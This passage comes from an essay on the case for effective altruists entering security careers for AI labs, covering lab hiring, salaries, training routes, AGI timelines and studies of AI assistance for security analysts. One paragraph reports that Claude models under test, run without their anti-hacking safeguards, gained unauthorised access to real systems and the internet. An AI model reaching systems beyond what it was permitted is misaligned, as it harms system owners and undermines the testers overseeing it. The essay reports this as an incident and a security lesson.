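Yonatan Cale, the former security developer who had asked for more heads of security, liked the idea of a consultancy but wanted it to begin with one or two organisations and expand to ten only if that worked. He thought even the small version would be hard in several unexpected ways. With or without a consultancy, he thought it healthy for one person inside each organisation to be personally responsible for security. That person needs the power to make decisions, and enough knowledge either to make them well or to check other people's advice. He said consultancies are often not responsible in this sense. A consultant can move on to the next client after recommending that researchers lose direct access to the weights, whereas someone on the staff has to deal with the researchers afterwards.

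Cale's argument is convincing for a frontier lab, where security decisions come up every day and affect almost every employee. It is weaker for a charity with six staff, whose operations manager might do well with a good adviser to call. It also shows only that the organisation must employ the responsible person and give them authority, not that the person must come from the EA community.

The large labs have since combined employees with outside specialists. In October 2024 Anthropic planned to have an in-house team with experience of state-backed attackers, insiders and incident response, and to hire various outside firms to attack its systems and report what they found. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral, a security company, would work alongside its own teams and use its models to look for weaknesses, though neither company proposed to hand over responsibility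 for its security.

Three incidents in 2026 illustrate why that would be difficult. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that some Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The testers had intentionally run the models without their usual safeguards against hacking, and an outside company's misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* identifies the company as Irregular, an Israeli start-up. The Information says its chief executive is Dan Lahav. He co-wrote RAND's report on model weights, so few specialists are likely to understand better why AI labs need security.

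The incidents involved a model getting out rather than a theft, but they raise the same question of responsibility. Anthropic had to explain them to the public and described them as partly "a failure of operational security". It then drew up stricter rules for its outside testers, including continuous monitoring and test environments with no internet access. A lab needs its own staff who understand the work well enough to decide what to demand of an adviser like Irregular and to check that it complies.

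### The 2019 forecasts and the teams that followed

Some people had advised against security careers for a different reason. Replying to a reader, a co-author of the 2019 post recalled that the main worry was that there might be few important security jobs over the next couple of decades. If there were only a dozen, a movement could easily train too many people for them.

In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated that work on global catastrophic risks needed about 3 to 15 security experts, mostly for AI. They thought demand would more likely than not exceed 25 by 2029. They also thought it at least plausible that demand would exceed 75 by then if the projects building advanced AI grew and attacks on them became much more intense and sophisticated.

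Anthropic alone had probably passed the middle figure within five years. It had two part-time security staff in 2022. One of them, who had since left, said in February 2024 that the team had grown to a few dozen under Jason Clinton, an experienced recruit from Google. He or she added that it was due to double soon. The Information reported in December 2023 that the company had grown that year from 85 employees to 300. If "a few dozen" meant about thirty, security made up around a tenth of the staff.

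Later figures for lab security teams are harder to find, but a rough estimate is possible for Anthropic. Anthropic wrote in its May 2025 policy that meeting the ASL-3 standard would probably require 5 to 10% of employees to work on security or closely related tasks. Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic's Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) puts the company's headcount at about 2,300 at the end of 2025. If Anthropic met that expectation, about 115 to 230 employees worked on security or closely related tasks, though the real number could be outside this range.

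If all security staff count, the 2019 forecasts were too low. Anthropic alone had probably passed 75 about four years before the forecast date, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind need security staff too. But the forecasts were about experts in jobs focused on GCR, and many people in a lab's security department don't fit that description. A Databricks conference biography of Clinton lists compliance, physical security and IT among the work he guides at Anthropic. Someone who sets up laptops is not the kind of expert Zabel and Muehlhauser were looking for in 2018. Even if only a third of the estimated staff counted, though, Anthropic would have had about 40 to 75, enough to pass the middle forecast on its own, so the fear that there would be almost no jobs was wrong.

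The same growth is evidence against the claim that labs would struggle to hire. The security team grew from two part-timers to a few dozen people in about two years, and very few of those who took up the advice in 2019 could have become experts by then. Anthropic's total staff more than doubled within months before the end of 2025, according to Observer, so the security team would have had to double too just to keep its share. Most of the recruits must already have had the skills.

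The labs could also attract senior people. Clinton had spent more than a decade at Google, where his work included defence against advanced attackers. The Stack reported that Anthropic later hired Netflix's former security chief above him. OpenAI recruited the chief information security officer of Palantir, an American data-analysis company with many government customers, according to heise online's *From Palantir to OpenAI*. Open Philanthropy could not get experienced professionals of this kind in 2018.

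However, we can't tell from a headcount why people joined. Anthropic is well known for its concern about the dangers of AI, and some of its security recruits may have turned down better offers because they shared that concern. If many did, the mission helped the company hire, which supports part of what Zabel and Muehlhauser believed. But that would not show that the recruits had to come from the EA community, or that they had entered security because of the mission.

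Even a large security team may not be good enough. Reviewers placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or below RAND's level 3 in late 2026, after years of hiring. Anthropic was still advertising widely for security staff, including for incident response, when The Stack reported the arrival of its new security chief. A lab may have hired plenty of competent engineers and still be short of people who have fought off a foreign intelligence service.

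### Paying the market rate

Ben Rothke, a security manager who reviews books for the RSA Conference, a large industry event, argues in *Ben's Book of the Month* that much of the supposed skills shortage has more to do with firms refusing to pay market rates. An employer who offers $150,000 for someone whose market rate is $400,000 will get no good applicants, and may well conclude that no such people exist.

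The Information reported in August 2025 that security executives, by contrast, had long complained that too few people had the experience needed for these jobs, which are notoriously stressful and can burn people out. Each side has an interest in its own account. Rothke belongs to a profession whose pay would rise if employers accepted his view, and an executive may prefer blaming the labour market to asking for a bigger budget.

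Both can be right, depending on how long one is prepared to wait. The number of people who have spent ten years fighting state attackers is fixed this year, so higher pay only moves them from one employer to another. That fully solves the problem for a lab, which needs perhaps a few hundred people and does not have to care much whether a bank is left short of staff. The world may benefit less if the lab takes them from a government agency or from a supplier whose software the lab relies on. Over a decade, high salaries should also draw more people into the profession, whether or not a movement encourages them.

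A frontier lab can certainly afford competitive salaries for security staff. Observer puts Anthropic's annualized revenue in April 2026 at more than $30 billion. If the company employed 230 security staff at a million dollars a year each, far more than most would cost, the total would be less than 1% of that revenue. When a lab of this size can't fill a security job because the salary is too low, it has chosen not to offer more.

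Many small nonprofits, by contrast, cannot afford more than one security specialist, as Bloomfield's review notes. The review cites official figures that put the median pay of an American information security analyst above $100,000 in 2021, and a head of security would typically earn more. For a research group with a budget of $2 million, one expert at $500,000 would take up a quarter of the budget. The group would also have to explain why it paid that person several times as much as its researchers.

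The argument for mission-driven staff is strongest at small organisations, because someone who cares about the work may accept a fraction of the market salary. But a small organisation's only specialist has no senior colleague to ask, so that person must be experienced as well as committed, which rules out most beginners. A funder could pay a market salary for an expert shared by several groups, but Open Philanthropy's 2018 search suggests that money alone is not enough, because doubling the salary would have attracted more candidates without making Open Philanthropy any better at choosing between them.

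### Staff the labs already had

In the summer of 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI moved some of their existing staff into security work. ITPro reports that Anthropic announced on 31 August that it was seconding 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, which is about the size of its whole security staff at the end of 2025, on the rough estimate above. OpenAI reportedly moved production engineers to security, also in August.

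A good engineer with instructions could carry out much of what Anthropic planned. The company would block outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, retire old services, check identities more strictly on internal systems, and cut the number of people and programs able to reach the model weights or customers' data. Its engineers already knew the systems, which an outside hire would have needed months to learn. But they still needed someone senior to choose the right measures and decide their order.

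If a company can do this within weeks, it could presumably have done it a year earlier. Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters, in a story carried by NDTV, that anyone there who could access the company's code could also see the technical details of many of its projects. It does not take an intelligence veteran to see the danger in that. Ordinary employees saw it, but some of them concluded that management put competition first. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI's spokesperson replied that protecting its technology was a matter of national importance and that its recent actions showed the security programme was working.

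The employees who complained already had the concern that mission-driven newcomers are supposed to bring, and by their account it was not enough. Adding another worried junior to the security team might not have helped, but a head of security with twenty years' experience and several other job offers could at least have threatened to resign.

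## The advice to work in industry or government first

A lab that expects attacks by foreign intelligence services is a bad place for beginners to learn from their mistakes, and a small research group often has nobody to teach them. So the people who urged EA members to go into security mostly told them to spend some years in a strong security team in industry or government first, then move to an AI lab or a safety organisation. This experience-first advice allows for the fact that juniors can't do a senior person's job, but it takes years to work. It also works only if people find a good first employer, learn the right things there and eventually leave.

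### The advice in 2019 and 2023

Zabel and Muehlhauser's "current best guess" was that interested people should look for training in a top industry team, such as Google's or another big technology company's. They also suggested "maybe" looking in government, for instance at the NSA or GCHQ, the American and British electronic intelligence agencies. Some large companies and government bodies train graduates who already have a technical background. But Zabel and Muehlhauser had not investigated how best to enter the field, and the people they had consulted disagreed about it.

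The Centre for Effective Altruism awarded the post first place in the EA Forum's prize for June (CEA 2019). Its recommendation was narrower than the headline alone might suggest. It was meant mainly for people with a technical background who could train fairly quickly and might enjoy security work even if they never got a job related to GCR. They also had to be comfortable with the risk of finding no such job within a couple of years. According to the post, the training would likely be very challenging, mostly for technical reasons. When a reader asked how much talent it took, the answer was closer to "not for people who struggled with school maths" than to requiring extraordinary ability.

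In 2023 Bloomfield explained more fully why newcomers should start elsewhere. Some of the organisations they most want to help are small and may not be able to mentor them in every technical area they need. At a company with mature security, a beginner can see good practice and what stops even a good company from following it completely. Asking experienced colleagues what is feasible is quicker than discovering every obstacle alone. His list of suitable employers was longer than the 2019 list and included banks, consultancies, companies that run security for others, security software firms and specialised government bodies. People without a degree could begin in IT support.

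That April, 80,000 Hours, which had published his review, put security among its highest-ranked careers. *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* mentions conversations in which people at key organisations, especially AI labs, often called these jobs very important and hard to fill. It also cites an official projection that the number of information security analysts in the United States would grow by 35% between 2021 and 2031. Someone who never found a job at an important organisation would still have skills that other employers wanted.

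The projection shows that there would be security jobs, but most of them would have nothing to do with AI labs. The labs' complaint is more relevant, though 80,000 Hours did not say which jobs were hard to fill. If they were senior ones, a student could help only after several years, and the labs' needs might have changed by then. (The organisation's 2026 profile, 80,000 Hours' *AI security*, favours people who already have security experience and tells beginners to start as soon as they can.)

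### What the years are meant to supply

A commenter on the 2019 post gave the most useful list of what to look for in a first job: good technical mentorship, experience responding to real threats, practice attacking systems, and work with colleagues outside security. The commenter was almost certainly Jeffrey Ladish. The comment mentions having been in charge of all security at a start-up called Reserve, and Stanford's *Jeffrey Ladish* names him as Reserve's former chief information security officer.

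Mentorship matters because security staff often never learn whether they were right. An experienced colleague who reads an analyst's reasoning can catch some errors long before an attacker exposes them. Ladish expected big technology companies to offer better mentorship than average, but did not think this was guaranteed.

Ladish wanted newcomers to work at a company with enough exposed systems, and enough people trying to get into them, to learn what attacks look like. An analyst at a firm that attackers mostly ignore sees mainly false alarms and gets little practice deciding how to respond to real ones.

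Ladish thought there was "no substitute" for learning how to attack a system. Yonatan Cale later warned against spending years on attacks to prepare for defensive work. Both can be right, because a defender can learn a great deal from a few months of breaking into systems but much less from a fifth year of it. Bloomfield also preferred defensive jobs for most people. He thought testing clients' defences was valuable experience but gave a narrower view of a company's security and less exposure to how hard it is to fix the problems found. For example, a tester can recommend that a company replace its login system, but the company's own staff have to do the work, which may take a year.

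A head of security constantly needs to be good at working with non-technical people. This skill is easy to overlook because a beginner can do well for years without it. Ladish pointed out that in some large companies, a specialist finds the flaws and other teams get them fixed. That specialist may become very good at finding flaws without ever having to persuade a finance director to accept a slower login.

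A reader who worked at a large company with at least ten separate security teams asked which jobs would prepare someone well or badly. One of the 2019 authors guessed that the best jobs would involve many kinds of problem, very capable attackers and developing some new solutions. A job at a famous company won't necessarily offer any of this. Someone could spend five years in one of those teams checking the same kind of software for the same kinds of flaw, and leave with an excellent CV but little practice in setting priorities for a whole organisation.

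Employees of a company like Google can try security work with little difficulty by moving between teams. One Google employee commented on the post by Zabel and Muehlhauser that it had led them to apply for a six-month internal rotation as a security engineer, starting the following Tuesday.

### Big companies and start-ups

Nova DasSarma, who was then responsible for both computing infrastructure and security at Anthropic, compared large companies with start-ups in a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours. She was mainly advising people who wanted to build and run computer systems, but she thought infrastructure and security went hand in hand. She said a beginner would get more mentorship at a place like Google, but that Google had already solved many of the hardest problems and engineers there had to follow a specific procedure to launch a product. At the start-ups where she had worked, she had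 to identify the problems, draw a solution on paper and build it with whatever tools she chose.

A security engineer from Google may know how an excellent system works without knowing how to build one from nothing. That was a serious limitation for someone joining Anthropic in early 2022, when the company was small and had little security in place. By the end of 2025, it had grown so much that its problems were closer to those of a big technology firm. Which first job prepares a newcomer better therefore depends partly on how large the lab will be when they are ready to join, which they can't know in advance.

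DasSarma's career did not follow the 2019 advice. She had been a system administrator for university research teams and then a data engineer at several technology companies. She said experience with a large system was "pretty important" for the security staff Anthropic wanted, but that people from many backgrounds could be useful because so much basic work remained. She thought the most important thing was a creative mind that looked for ways around a barrier. She also recommended that beginners build their own service and release it publicly, because users do things its maker never expected.

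Ladish took a similar route. He studied evolutionary biology and, after Reserve, helped build Anthropic's security programme through his consulting company, Gordian, according to SCAI's *Jeffrey LADISH* (2025). Jason Clinton, who led Anthropic's security team as it grew, fits the advice much better because he came from Google. These three successes don't show which route works most often, because we don't know how many others tried each one and failed. But two of the three got into security work at a frontier lab without years in a top security team, when the lab was small enough to need generalists.

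Ladish nevertheless warned against most start-ups. Working at Reserve was good for him because the company valued security and let him run it, but most start-ups do not value security. A beginner running security alone at such a company would have a senior title but no mentors, money or authority.

### Government and clearances

Ladish had more doubts about government. He expected senior work at the NSA, the CIA or military intelligence to be valuable, but thought junior staff would have less choice over which problems they worked on and fewer good mentors. One of the post's authors broadly agreed, and said this was roughly why the post had put "maybe" before government jobs. Neither claimed to be very certain.

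The same author mentioned an advantage that no company can offer. A newcomer with a strong security clearance might learn classified information about how to repel state attackers. If they later joined a lab, they could not share it with colleagues who lacked clearance, but knowing that a certain kind of attack works would affect what they chose to protect first.

But a junior employee may not see much of this material. Intelligence agencies generally show secrets only to people who need them for a particular task, even among staff with the right clearance. Two years maintaining an agency's internal network might teach a newcomer less about foreign hackers than two years at a firm that investigates their break-ins. Applicants would need to know which team they would join before accepting such a job, and the agency may not be able to tell them.

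Government service has other drawbacks. Bloomfield warned that established bureaucracies often resist change, and advised people in them to reassess regularly whether their work was making a difference. 80,000 Hours says government jobs pay less than others in AI security, but that being able to get a clearance keeps important options open. Another commenter in 2019 suggested working for a contractor such as the American defence company Raytheon, where an employee could get a clearance and do security work for the government at significantly better pay.

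### The disagreement about consulting

In 2019 Ladish suggested the specialist firms Trail of Bits, NCC Group and FireEye as places to gain experience that is hard to get elsewhere. Bloomfield's list of good employers also included consultancies. But a junior consultant who spent a year at a large consulting company, working on five client projects, advised others against it.

On this account, most projects did not improve security. Typically, the consultants asked whether the client had installed a certain product. If the client had considered it but found it too expensive, the consultants reported that the system was highly insecure for that reason. Other projects scored each system from 1 to 5, based on little more than an impression, and then used the scores in elaborate calculations. The consultant mainly learned to handle administration and make slides, and thought that studying independently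 would have taught more about security.

The consultant admitted that five projects at one company are a small sample, but a handful of colleagues shared the consultant's view. A security specialist at a large European energy producer added that colleagues there had been similarly disappointed by consultancies they had hired, including some well-known ones.

Still, the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because "consulting" covers very different jobs. A junior who helps investigate break-ins learns how real intruders work, while one at the same company who fills in assessment forms may never encounter any. The job on offer should therefore matter more to an applicant than the employer's name.

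### Whether people would come back

People who take even a well-chosen first job may not want to leave it. After seven years at a large technology company, they may have a mortgage, a team they like and shares they would lose by resigning. They may also change their mind about the dangers of AI. A commenter on the 2019 post said that many security people they knew thought EA's concerns about global catastrophe were mistaken, for various reasons. Entrants would therefore spend years among colleagues who did not share their motive and might have good arguments against it.

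If security skills keep their value everywhere, as 80,000 Hours reassured readers in 2023, people can safely enter the field, but they are also more likely to stay in industry or government. Zabel and Muehlhauser wanted recruits who might be interested in the profession even without a GCR job. Such people are the least likely to regret the choice, but perhaps also the least likely to give up a good position for a less certain one.

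Supporters of the advice can answer that coming back no longer requires much sacrifice. In 2018 Open Philanthropy offered an unusual job with little prestige. By 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, frontier companies paid security staff a lot, and even nonprofits and small companies could offer salaries comparable to those of other security jobs. A security manager at a bank might see a post at Anthropic as a promotion. Staying in touch with the movement may also help people return, and by December 2019 its members had a Facebook group for people interested in security careers.

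But this answer weakens the case for recruiting mission-driven people. If a lab's salary and reputation can bring back someone whose concern about catastrophe has faded, they should also attract professionals who never had that concern. The lab could then hire either, and it would matter less that the movement had trained one of them. Mission-driven people make the most difference when they leave industry for jobs that don't attract others, such as those at a small nonprofit that can't match market salaries, but the lower pay there also makes staying in industry most tempting.

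### The market for first jobs

The consultant who regretted the job had found it quickly. By this account, consultancies were so short of staff that some would hire anyone with basic IT knowledge who could do part of the work. The market for beginners was very different in 2026.

*Is Cybersecurity a Good Career in 2026?* (CyberDesserts, 2026), a blog post by someone with twenty years' experience at security vendors, cites figures from Lightcast, a labour-market data company. In late 2024, the United States had 10% more entry-level security workers than jobs, but 24% too few mid-career workers. Only 7% of security workers had come straight from education, and the rest had first worked in related technical or operational jobs. The post also cites a March 2026 estimate from CyberSeek, which tracks the security labour market, that American employers could fill only 74% of their open security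 positions.

The shortage of security staff is real, but it does little to help beginners get hired. An employer with ten vacancies for experienced analysts can't fill them with graduates unless it is willing to train them. Training is expensive, and a trained analyst can leave for a competitor, so each employer may prefer to wait for others to do the training, and the shortage of experienced people continues. The advice to get experience first assumes that enough good employers will pay to train beginners.

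The companies where Zabel and Muehlhauser recommended working first have cut back on hiring graduates. *Life and Career Advice*, a set of slides by Alex Stamos for a Stanford course, cites figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire showing that new graduates made up 15% of hires at the biggest technology companies before the pandemic and 7% in 2024. Advertisements for entry-level software engineering jobs fell by about 65% between January 2022 and January 2025, while the number of computer science graduates entering the market grew by around 40%.

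AI may be part of the reason. Stamos also cites research from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab on the occupations most exposed to AI. In those occupations, employment fell by 13 to 16% among workers aged 22 to 25 between late 2022 and mid-2025, but rose by 6 to 9% among workers over 30. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 20%. In an August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen estimated that employment of young people in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

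None of these studies is specifically about security. Part of the fall in advertisements may also have been a correction after heavy hiring during the pandemic rather than an effect of AI, since it is measured from January 2022, several months before ChatGPT appeared. But entry-level security work seems at least as exposed to AI as junior programming. CyberDesserts argues that AI is taking over the first review of alerts, logs and vulnerability scans, which is how analysts have traditionally learned judgement. If so, newcomers could lose both entry-level jobs and the practice those jobs used to provide.

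The best reply is that newcomers don't have to start as security analysts. Most people in the field entered from a related job, and Bloomfield's review already recommended IT support and software as ways in. DasSarma thought infrastructure work attracted fewer applicants than general software jobs. EA's recruits may also be stronger than the average applicant, although they will compete with other strong applicants for places on the best teams.

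An indirect route into security still adds time. Someone who spends two years in IT support, and then needs seven more on a security team to become senior, will take nine years in total. The first two years are useful, because a defender who has run a network knows how people really use it, but the delay matters to anyone who expects AI to advance quickly.

### Whether AI would arrive first

The percentages below are invented to illustrate how these risks combine, since nobody has tracked enough recruits to measure the real ones. Suppose 100 people take the advice. If 30% of them become senior, and 40% of those then move into a relevant job, that leaves 12 people. If there is also a 50% chance that the need still exists when they are ready, the expected number falls to 6.

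The 30% is perhaps the hardest input to defend. One commenter on the 2019 post suspected that working in security makes people good at security less reliably than working in machine learning makes them good at machine learning, especially if they want broad skills. The commenter had only modest experience of the field and called the claim unsubstantiated. But if it is right, many entrants will spend years in the profession without acquiring the judgement a lab needs.

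The table shows what happens when one input changes at a time.

| Illustrative case | Become senior | Then move to a relevant job | Chance the need is still open | Expected number from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 30% | 40% | 50% | 6 |
| More people come back | 30% | 60% | 50% | 9 |
| Fewer become senior | 15% | 40% | 50% | 3 |
| AI advances sooner | 30% | 40% | 20% | 2.4 |
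| The need is certain to remain | 30% | 40% | 100% | 12 |

Six is an average, and the actual number would probably be different because the 100 people all depend on the same AI progress. In this simple model, either 12 arrive in time or none do, so a risk-averse funder might prefer a project that reliably supplies five. The calculation also ignores whom the labs would have hired otherwise. If they would have found somebody just as good for half of the jobs, only three of the expected six make a difference. Still, three extra people who can lead the defence of a frontier lab might be very valuable, and most of the other 97 would have decent careers. Those who would otherwise have done something more useful lose the most.

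The need could end because a state has already stolen the models that matter most, labs have filled the jobs with other people, or AI can do the work. Very capable AI would not necessarily end it, though. Zabel and Muehlhauser expected attacks on AI projects to increase as the technology advanced, in which case a lab could need good defenders more than ever in the last years before AI replaced them.

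Somebody who starts in 2027 and needs seven years will be ready in 2034, which is late according to many forecasts made in 2026. In July, about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website, put the arrival of the first general AI system in October 2032. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the length of the tasks AI systems could complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take, was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. If that continued for two years, the systems could handle tasks 40 to 64 times as long. The trend may slow, but a newcomer in 2027 would be betting that it will.

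Other forecasters expect much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date for artificial general intelligence of 2050 among its panel of experts and 2047 among people with an outstanding record of prediction, assuming it arrives before 2100. Its definition requires the AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could do a great deal of security work, or be well worth stealing, long before that. Even so, if these forecasts are roughly right, someone who graduates in 2027 could finish the seven years and still have more than a decade to be useful.

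A graduate who started in 2019 was in a much better position. Seven years later, in 2026, the leading labs' security still fell well short. Because the need remained, the calculation gives 12 senior people from 100 such entrants rather than 6. The advice had enough time to work, but this doesn't prove that it succeeded, because the other percentages are guesses. Someone who gives the same advice to a graduate in 2027 has to assume either that AI will advance more slowly than many forecasters expect or that becoming senior takes much less than seven years.

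## Whether training or AI tools can shorten the path to expertise

The seven years in the calculation above is a guess at how long it takes to become senior through ordinary jobs. A good training programme might be faster, and AI tools might let people do expert work before they know everything an expert knows. The most concrete claim for training comes from Jason Clinton, who in 2023 invited members of the EA movement to join a book club on security.

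### Clinton's book club

Clinton was then at Google, where he had spent three years leading the team that secured the infrastructure behind the Chrome browser. The team's work included defending against insiders and the skilled, usually state-backed attackers that worry AI labs. In his announcement, *EA infosec*, he said he had built the team from security specialists and strong software engineers interested in security. He said he had successfully retrained the engineers over 18 months. They spent the first five months learning theory from the same book the club would read.

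The club would read *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020) by Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, a 555-page book that draws on Google's practice. It would meet by video for an hour every two weeks, discuss two chapters each time, and finish after about eleven meetings. Clinton expected the reading to take one to two hours per meeting, so the reading and meetings together would take about 22 to 33 hours, less than a working week. His trainees at Google had also practised on their own and sat in on security reviews. He told readers that the club was a significant first step but not enough for a career change.

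The programme was also not meant for beginners. When a reader asked which parts a recent graduate couldn't follow, Clinton answered, "Unfortunately, all of it." He wanted people with about three years' experience of real systems, though he thought a master's degree in computer science might do instead. A graduate who took the same route as his engineers would therefore need about four and a half years, three of them in ordinary software work. That is much less than seven years, but it leads to a place on a security team, and Clinton did not claim that his trainees could run one. The programme saves the most time for people who are already engineers, who could start in 2027 and finish by 2028 or 2029.

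People in the United States, Britain and Australia had signed up with Clinton before the first meeting on 1 April 2023. According to Databricks, he moved to Anthropic that month as its first chief information security officer. Readers later asked how the first round had gone and whether there would be another, but nobody had answered them under the post by August 2026. The post has no figures on attendance or what became of the members.

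The evidence for the Google programme is not much better. Clinton did not say how many engineers began it, how many dropped out or how he judged success. The first trainees had finished at most about eighteen months before he wrote, even if the programme started on his first day as team leader. But he depended on these people to protect Google's systems, so he had good reason to notice if they couldn't do the work. He could also choose strong engineers who already liked the subject, which a movement appealing to a few thousand readers can't do.

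### What a course can pass on

Experienced engineers start with some relevant knowledge. *Reliability, security, and AI risk*, a set of notes on the book's first chapter, repeats the chapter's example of an electronic door lock. An engineer who worries about accidents makes the lock open when the power fails, so that people can get out. A security engineer has to consider that somebody might cut the power to get in, and may prefer a lock that stays shut. Both know how locks work, and the first only has to get used to assuming that there is an attacker.

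Judging threats in this systematic way is called threat modelling, and a course can teach it well, because trainees can practise on many designs while someone more experienced corrects them. Other lessons in the chapter are also easy to teach, such as giving employees only the access they need for their jobs and requiring a second person's approval for sensitive operations. Even incident response is partly teachable. Google has a standard emergency procedure with a clear chain of command, which it modelled on the one US government agencies use to coordinate their responses.

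The chapter gives less help with decisions. When a company discovers a dangerous flaw, it can install the repair at once and risk breaking something, or test the repair first and leave the flaw open for longer. The book correctly calls this "a risk assessment and a business decision", but this is where a beginner would most like advice. Watching senior colleagues make such decisions probably helps, and Clinton's trainees at Google could do that, but the members of a book club could not.

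Serious intrusions are so rare that someone could complete an 18-month programme without seeing one, and written cases are only a partial substitute. The book describes how, in 2014, an attacker took over the administrative tools of Code Spaces, a company that stored other people's software, and destroyed the business within hours by deleting its data and all the backups. The case teaches readers to keep backups somewhere else. But they know from the first sentence that it is an attack, whereas the State Department's team had to work that out from an alarm that had gone off falsely before. Surprise exercises come closer to the real thing, though participants still know that something will happen eventually.

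Spy cases are even harder to teach because employers rarely publish investigations of their own staff. Clinton said the club would discuss publicly known incidents and avoid confidential cases from private organisations. The Ding case became public in such detail only because prosecutors took it to court. No public course can teach classified knowledge of how states attack. A lab preparing to defend against foreign intelligence services needs all of these kinds of knowledge, so it can train part of a team this way but will have to find the rest of the experience elsewhere.

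The commenter on the 2019 post doubted that security careers reliably produce good security people, for two reasons. People who worked in security seemed to differ from others in personality or mindset, in ways the commenter found hard to describe. Skill also might not carry over, so someone could become good at securing web browsers and still have trouble with a broader problem such as biosecurity. Another reason may be that security work gives poor feedback, whereas a machine learning researcher can usually test whether a change improved a model.

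If the commenter is right about mindset, Clinton's choice of trainees may explain much of his success. His own career is some evidence against the other worry, since he protected a browser's infrastructure and went on to guide everything from incident response to physical security at an AI lab. But by then he had worked for 24 years, eleven of them in security. Clinton claimed only that good engineers could become useful members of a specialised team in 18 months, which could be true even if few of them ever become good across the whole field.

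Employers seem to value an engineering background too. In an advertisement for security engineers to protect its computing clusters, Anthropic asks for 5 to 15 or more years of software engineering on critical systems. It also asks for deep expertise in threat modelling and the ability to mentor others, so a product engineer would probably still need something like Clinton's programme before applying.

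### Anthropic's temporary reassignment

In 2026 Anthropic moved software engineers into security much faster than Clinton had at Google. Anthropic said in a statement on 31 August that its security team had begun a company-wide effort in early April. The company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. ITPro nevertheless presented the effort as a secondment that Anthropic was announcing at the end of August.

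The teams' quick return suggests the engineers did useful work under direction, but it doesn't show any of them became security specialists. Anthropic did not say how many of the 150 worked on security rather than reliability or privacy, what training they received, who checked their work or how many stayed on. A few months of retiring old services is good experience, but most of these engineers presumably went back to building products.

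Anthropic also said the effort had overlooked its model evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. The incidents it disclosed in July had happened in these evaluations. Another 150 engineers would not necessarily have helped, because someone first had to notice that the evaluations belonged on the list. The company's experienced security staff directed the work and also missed the omission, so having senior people did not guarantee that someone would notice it.

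### AI help for novices and experts

AI tools may let a person use an expert's knowledge without first acquiring it. The most encouraging result comes from *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026), which studied reverse engineering, the work of finding out what a program does without seeing its source code. Defenders use it to analyse malicious software, for example.

The researchers recruited 24 self-described novices and 24 self-described experts. Each person examined two programs, one with an AI assistant and one without, and explained in writing how each program worked. Two researchers marked the explanations out of 8, and the team divided each mark by the minutes spent. With the assistant, novices nearly doubled their rate, from 0.04 to 0.07 marks per minute. If the assistant made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance about 3% of the time. The experts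 gained little, and novices with AI help were no longer measurably slower than the experts.

This result is striking but has limits. The study was so small that it could have missed a moderate difference between the experts and the assisted novices. The novices had two years' experience on average, so many of them were not complete beginners. Marks per minute also measure speed as well as understanding. Across both programs, experts averaged about 4.8 marks out of 8 and novices about 3.1, and a lab that has just found suspicious activity on its servers might prefer to wait an hour for the fuller answer. Some experts also lost time to the assistant's false claims about security flaws.

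Another study looked at a task closer to a junior analyst's daily work. Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, asked 24 people who studied or researched cybersecurity, none of them professional analysts, to decide whether samples of network traffic were normal or part of an intrusion. They caught 59% of the intrusions working alone and 75% with help from GPT-4. Their F1 score, which also takes false alarms into account and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.65 to 0.77 with that help, higher than the 0.67 GPT-4 scored on its own.

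However, all 24 participants worked alone first and then with the assistant, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Each judged only four samples. In a parallel test, 34 people sorted forged emails from real ones, with the order of the two conditions varied, and the score rose only from 0.81 to 0.84 with the assistant. People in that test also tended to follow the assistant when it sounded confident, whether or not it was right. Across both tasks, participants corrected 28 wrong answers after good advice. In 8 cases they gave up a right answer for the assistant's wrong one, and in 14 they ignored the assistant when it was right. Knowing when to overrule the assistant is itself a kind of expertise, but the study had no expert group, so it can't show whether professionals would have done better.

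A larger trial found much smaller benefits from AI. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, tested 157 people for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They gave half the participants, chosen at random, access to leading models, including GPT-5, for exercises in attacking computer systems. On the easiest exercise, access raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for people with a technical background. But most of the differences were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder exercises with or without AI. Novices gained most at the start, where AI seems to have given them some basic skills or the motivation to continue. The models also refused some requests from half the people with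 access, though refusals may be less of a problem for defenders.

Security companies report bigger effects. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, ran a randomised study with Dropzone AI, which sells the tool being tested. Analysts with the tool investigated two alerts 45% and 61% faster than those without it, and were 22% and 29% more accurate. The association says Dropzone did not influence its research. The 148 participants varied in experience, but the published summary doesn't separate beginners from veterans, so it's hard to tell whether the tool narrows the gap between them.

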